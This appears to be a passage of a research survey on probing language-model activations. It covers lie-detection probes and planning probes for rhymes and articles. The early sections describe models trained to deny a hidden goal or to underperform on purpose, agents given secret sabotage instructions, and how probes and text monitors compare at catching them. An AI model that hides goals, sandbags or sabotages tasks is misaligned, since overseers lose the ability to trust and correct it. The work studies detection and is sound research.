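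Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained much better results on seven of the same models. They trained probes on about 153,000 of 163,016 transcripts in which the context or common knowledge settles what is false. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads activations from six layers and many tokens at once. After each denial, it compares the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to "Did you respond truthfully?" Across the seven models and an eighth model of their own, the median AUROC was 0.908. Comparing the probabilities the model itself assigned to the two answers did as well, with a median of 0.913, which suggests that much of the information was already close to the output.

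The eighth model promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only to users described in the system prompt as enterprise customers. It denies this goal to everyone. The probe separated these false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 for enterprise customers and 0.75 for free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may "believe" it has no hidden goal. Another explanation is that training kept the model's behaviour for free users close to the original model's, so the probe may detect the effects of training on a topic rather than a belief about it.

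The probe did worst, with an AUROC of 0.63, on a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics. The researchers argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when someone merely asks about it, and they support this by showing that the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the behaviour. Cooney and colleagues had found that models of this kind reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. Both findings could be right, since a model might act on a goal without recognising it when asked. But if an Othello probe misreads a square, researchers can't explain the error by revising the correct answer, because the moves played determine the board.

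### Sabotage

Sabotage by AI agents is easier to grade, because a log records what the agent did. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents ordinary computer tasks and, in some runs, secret instructions to do something else as well. After every step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and used their probes to compare the answers "Yes" and "No". Another language model had labelled each step as part of the main task or the secret one.

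On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, the best probe on the largest Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On a second test, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The difference was greater at a strict threshold that flagged only 1% of innocent steps, where one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a text monitor did. Even that rate would produce many false alarms for long-running agents.

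The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because the secret instruction was in the agent's context and could affect its activations, while the text monitors did not receive the system prompt. A probe could therefore do better just by detecting the instruction. To limit this, the researchers counted steps as innocent if they came before the sabotage, even though the instruction was already present. An agent that came up with the sabotage itself would have no such instruction to detect.

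### Censored knowledge

Some open models from Chinese developers give false answers about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, so researchers can study dishonesty in them without having to train it. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and selected 90 test questions that Qwen3 32B tended to answer inaccurately. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they had some of the relevant knowledge, but they may not have believed the correct answer each time they gave a false one.

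Hollinsworth and colleagues used these questions to test probes on six models. On all but the smallest model, each of their four probe designs separated false from truthful answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98. They kept only answers that another language model had rated as clearly false or clearly truthful, which makes the task easier. Many false answers might also be recognizable by their official phrasing, and a baseline that uses only wording would show how many.

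One reason for choosing this setting was that a censored model that only reads the text should fail to flag censored falsehoods. But when Casademunt and colleagues asked censored Qwen3 models to classify their own answers, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Linear probes were about as accurate and took less compute. The main advantage of probes in this test may therefore be that they save compute, rather than that they detect knowledge the model won't reveal.

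Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods defined by what the model itself would otherwise have answered. They kept multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint towards another answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a lie. From the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model upwards, their largest probe could tell almost perfectly whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint, but so could the model itself when choosing between "Yes" and "No". A correct reading shows that the hint influenced the answer, but the model may have sincerely changed its mind rather than lied.

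### From written reasoning to activations

Developers are becoming more interested in activations because models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Lindsey writes that this trend makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly.

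Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder, a tool for inspecting activations, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the activation, not the truth of the description, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

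### Which game checks carry over

Several checks for board-state probes work in much the same way for belief probes. Researchers can compute a baseline from the wording alone, train the same probe on a network with random weights, and compare the effect of an edit with that of random vectors of equal length. They can also use separate examples to choose the layer and strength of an edit. None of these checks requires knowing what the model believes. The method of removing information and measuring the damage originated with language models.

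Choosing between two sets of labels is harder for language models than for Othello models. Ordinary Othello games contain many positions with each player to move, so a disc's colour does not determine whether it belongs to the player to move. In ordinary conversations, what is true, what the model believes and what it is supposed to say usually coincide, so researchers have to construct cases where they differ, such as rival trials, forced wrong answers and characters who deny facts.

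Grading an edit also requires a constructed setting, or a fact with one definite consequence, like the birth years that researchers edited in Llama-2. The secret-bit game is suitable because changing the bit from 1 to 0 inside the model should make it tell an ally 0 and a rival 1. Jayabahu's edits did not test this, because they added the same vector on every trial. A vector that only pushed the model towards answering "1" would make it truthful whenever the bit was 1. The edits still suggest that the best direction for reading need not be the best for changing behaviour. In one instructed model, when the bit was 1, the mixed probe's direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%, while the ally-trained probe's direction moved it between 16% and 93%.

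Searching for inputs that break a model would also require purpose-built models. In chess, a researcher can use the rules to classify every reply, however strange the game becomes. But a researcher searching for prompts that fool a lie detector would have to know that the model's belief stayed the same as the prompt changed. The search could start with the models built by Cooney and colleagues, who recommend training such models directly against detectors.

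Edits to unreachable boards have no real counterpart in language models, because nobody can list all the consequences of a belief that normal training would never produce. Side effects are hard to measure for the same reason. An edit to D4 should leave the other 63 squares unchanged, but an edit that makes a model believe Paris is in Italy should perhaps also change its beliefs about the capital of France.

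Researchers also cannot grade unsupervised features for completeness the way Karvonen, Wright and colleagues did with chess and Othello, because there is no list of everything a language model believes. They can at most check whether a method finds a goal that they planted in the model.

The test with two routes to the same board is harder to apply to language models' beliefs, because two prompts that leave the facts unchanged may still put a model into different roles. Chess networks that imitate weak players raise a similar question, but an engine can identify the strong move, and researchers can check whether the network still has the information to find it. With beliefs, researchers must first decide whether the role changes the right answer. Von Klinski and colleagues count a flat-earther persona's answer as a lie because the default assistant would disagree, while Hollinsworth and colleagues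 are willing to say that a free-tier persona sincerely lacks a goal that the same network pursues for paying customers.

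## Probing language models for plans

A language model's actions are the words it writes, so a plan inside the model would be a representation of later words that helps determine the current one. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives two conditions for such a plan. The first, forward planning, is that the representation causes a particular word or idea to appear more than one token later. The second, backward planning, is that the representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word or idea.

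A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the representation doesn't affect the next word, since the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", by contrast, the choice of "an" depends on the noun that follows.

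### Predictable words and useful leftovers

A language model can seem to have a plan when it has none, because later words are often predictable from the text so far. For example, a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan to do so. A Sokoban player's moves are predictable in the same way if the player follows a simple habit.

The second explanation is that information computed for the current word may happen to help with later ones. After "The dogs", a model needs the plural to write "bark" instead of "barks", and the same information helps it choose "their" a few words later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this explanation "breadcrumbs" and contrasts it with pre-caching, in which the model computes something now because it will be useful later. The paper tests for pre-caching with myopic training, which stops errors on later words from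 adjusting the computation at earlier positions. It finds little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict words up to five tokens ahead from the activations of Gemma 2. The features that looked most like pre-caching, or computation done for the sake of later words, contributed less to these predictions than features that helped predict the next word. A probe that predicts upcoming words in ordinary text may therefore rely mostly on breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the next word that also help predict later ones.

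Such predictions also have a short range. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that by eight tokens ahead, probes on ordinary text did no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the range depends on the task. Activations carried information mainly about the next few tokens when models generated strings from a grammar, but about more distant tokens when they searched for paths.

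The work on games suggests four checks for a claimed plan. A probe should beat a baseline computed from the text alone. Researchers should state the expected result of an edit in advance, check the edit for side effects, and include cases where a plan and a habit would lead to different outputs.

### Predicting an answer before it exists

*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the answer: its length, its number of reasoning steps, the animal a story would introduce, the option the model would choose after an explanation, whether its answer would be correct, and whether it would judge a statement accurately. They beat random guessing on all six. Within each model family, the probes predicted better on larger models for the properties compared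 across sizes.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, because many of these properties are easy to guess from the prompt. For example, a complicated mathematics problem needs more steps than a simple one, and a multiple-choice question about where Sammy might go to be where the people are has "populated areas" among its options. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only the accuracy its probes add to the strongest baseline, such as a classifier trained on the words of the question.

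Dong and colleagues' probes also worked on new datasets, for example when trained on one collection of mathematics problems and tested on another. This makes it less likely that the probes relied on memorised wording, but signs of a problem's difficulty may also carry over between datasets. Training and testing a text classifier on the same two collections, as in Garg's work on truth probes, would measure how much they do. An even stricter baseline would use the activations of a different language model given the same prompt. If these predict the first model's answer as well as its own activations do, the probe is probably detecting a property of the question rather than the first model's plans.

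Dong and colleagues leave open whether the models use the information that the probes decode. Hanna and Ameisen tested this for the story animals. At every layer, they replaced the activations at a prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to the other prompt's animal, and most kept the original one. A plan stored at earlier tokens could survive this patch, but the probes had decoded the animal from the same position that Hanna and Ameisen patched. The words before the animal also gave little sign of preparation. For instance, many animals other than a fox could follow "a small, curious".

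### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence for planning comes from rhyming couplets. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) approximated the MLP layers of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder that had 30 million features. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

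They then traced which features had led to the last word:

1. At the end of the first line, features for rhymes with "it" became active.
2. At the line break, these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. The "rabbit" features promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison, and later "rabbit" itself.

To test this account, the researchers edited the features. Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break led the model to write a different line that ended in "habit". In another experiment, they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" from another poem. They tried this edit at each token of the prompt, and it changed the last word of the line only when they made it at the line break.

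They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases (35 out of 50, if every poem received both words). For example, after a first line about grey clouds and falling rain, it wrote "And all the world is wet and green".

These edits have a clear expected result, and they distinguish planning from habit because "green" doesn't rhyme with "fall", so a model that simply continued the couplet would have little reason to end the line with "green". The side effects are less clear. The published lines mostly read well, but the researchers do not report how many lines the edit spoiled. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the researchers report neither the strength of the edits nor the probabilities without them.

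The active "rabbit" features would be weak evidence of planning without the edits, because a carrot in the first line already suggests a rabbit. The same applies to a later result described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), where a natural language autoencoder's output described an intention to end a couplet with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They also say that their examples are success cases, and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

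### The same test on other models

Other groups have edited models' representations at the end of a line and counted how often the next line had the new ending. Their methods differ, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Model | Edit | New ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a word at the line break | 70% |
| Ma and Rui | Gemma-3-27B | Patch the line break at the best layer | 63% |
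| Ma and Rui | Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Patch the line break at any one layer | Near 0% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3-8B and 14B | Swap rhyme features at the end of the line | About 40% |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | Patch the line break at all layers | 0.9% (0.3% unedited) |

Ma and Rui's probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each of the three families, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information there. Patching the last word of the first line instead affected the other two models' output, so they probably attend to that word when producing the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence moved from the last word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads carried most of it. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 78%.

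Jacopin's experiments, on models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, show how a side effect of an edit can be mistaken for evidence of planning. In one experiment, Jacopin injected "around" at the line break, and it became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 cases. The number of lines that ended in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38, but some of these lines just repeated "around" at the end. The number that ended in the rhyme group without containing "around" anywhere fell from 17 to 0. The edit changed the next word, but there was no sign that it created a new plan for the rhyme.

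The patching test in the table avoids this problem. Jacopin used pairs of poems whose text before the line break differed only in the last word, so the patch could carry little besides the rhyme. The test could have detected a success rate as low as 1.4%. Nainani and Watts (2025) likewise conclude in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that Gemma-2-2B improvises its rhymes. They found that it switches between planning and improvising on programming tasks, sometimes from one token to the next.

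Planning at the line break seems to require a fairly large model, but size alone is not enough. Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no effect, though it is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

### Whether the middle of the line prepares for the end

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more general conclusion. They report planning in all 23 models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme, they added a vector at a single token:

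1.5 × (average activation for the new rhyme − average activation for the old rhyme)

When they added it at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme at about their normal rhyming rate. This does not show planning, because a model that improvises would also attend to that word and get the new sound from it.

Their second test is more informative. They deleted the last word of a couplet's second line and asked the model to complete that line without seeing the first. One edited line began "Soaring above bathed in a golden", which leads naturally to "light". All the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they restored the new rhyme in edited lines at similar rates, so the words in the middle had changed to suit the new ending.

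However, the edit may affect the line's topic more than its rhyme. An average over lines ending in words like "light" and "night" contains some of their meaning as well as their sound, so the edited line may just be about light. Choosing rhyme groups with similar topics would help separate the two explanations.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen3's couplets. While steering the models towards a new rhyme, they supplied either the middle words that the models had written under this steering or the original ones. The new rhyme was about equally likely in both cases. But the steering may have hidden a small contribution from the middle words. Maar and colleagues' test removes every other source of the rhyme, so it can detect weaker preparation.

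The choice between "a" and "an" gives a clearer result, because the planned noun determines which is correct. Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions of professions and objects. Only the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and the two smallest models always wrote "a". Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong, whereas multiplying random features did not.

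Neither edit had much effect on nouns that take "a". Because "a" is the more common article, a model can get these right by defaulting to it, so they do not test for a plan. In a similar task, small models completed "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "are 1". They could do the subtraction but did not use its result to choose the verb.

### A puzzle with two solutions

None of these studies fully meets all four standards. The following design, with invented numbers, is an illustration of how one experiment could. The model receives this puzzle:

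*A house has two exits, which are equally far away. The street door needs the iron key and the garden door needs the brass key. You can carry only one key. Write down which key you take, the rooms you pass through, and the door you leave by.*

Both routes go through the hall and the kitchen, so one correct answer is "brass key, hall, kitchen, garden door". The model has to name the key first, but the right key depends on the door, which comes last. In half of the puzzles, the keys are swapped and the street door needs the brass key.

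The researchers would first shuffle the order and names of the doors and keys, and keep the puzzles in which the model almost always chooses the same door. If its choices split evenly, there is no settled plan to read, since the activations at the end of a given prompt are the same every time. They would then try to predict the door from the text alone. If the text classifier is right 58% of the time and a probe at the end of the prompt 85%, the probe recovers

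(0.85 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 64%

of the headroom.

For the edit, the researchers would take the average activation over puzzles where the model chooses the street door and subtract the average over puzzles where it chooses the garden door. Each average should include as many puzzles with iron keys as with brass keys, so that the difference represents the door and not the key. They would then add this vector to the activation at the end of prompts where the model normally chooses the garden door. The table gives the expected answers under four explanations.

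| What the edit changes | Street door needs iron | Street door needs brass |
|---|---|---|
| The planned door | Iron key, street door | Brass key, street door |
| A preference for the word "iron" | Iron key, street door | Iron key, garden door |
| Only the last word | Brass key, street door | Iron key, street door |
| Nothing that the model uses | Brass key, garden door | Iron key, garden door |

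The first two explanations predict the same answer when the street door needs the iron key, so they can be distinguished only with the swapped puzzles. In the third row, the model would plan forward but not backward, and would arrive at a door that its key doesn't open.

To check for side effects, the researchers would require the rooms to stay the same and ask the edited model which key opens each door. Its answers should not change, because the edit is meant to alter the choice of exit, not the model's information about the house. They would choose the strength of the edit on separate puzzles and compare the edit with random vectors of the same length. An answer would count as a success only if it gave the correct key, rooms and door. An edit that made the model begin with the word "street", as Jacopin's edits did with "around", would therefore fail.
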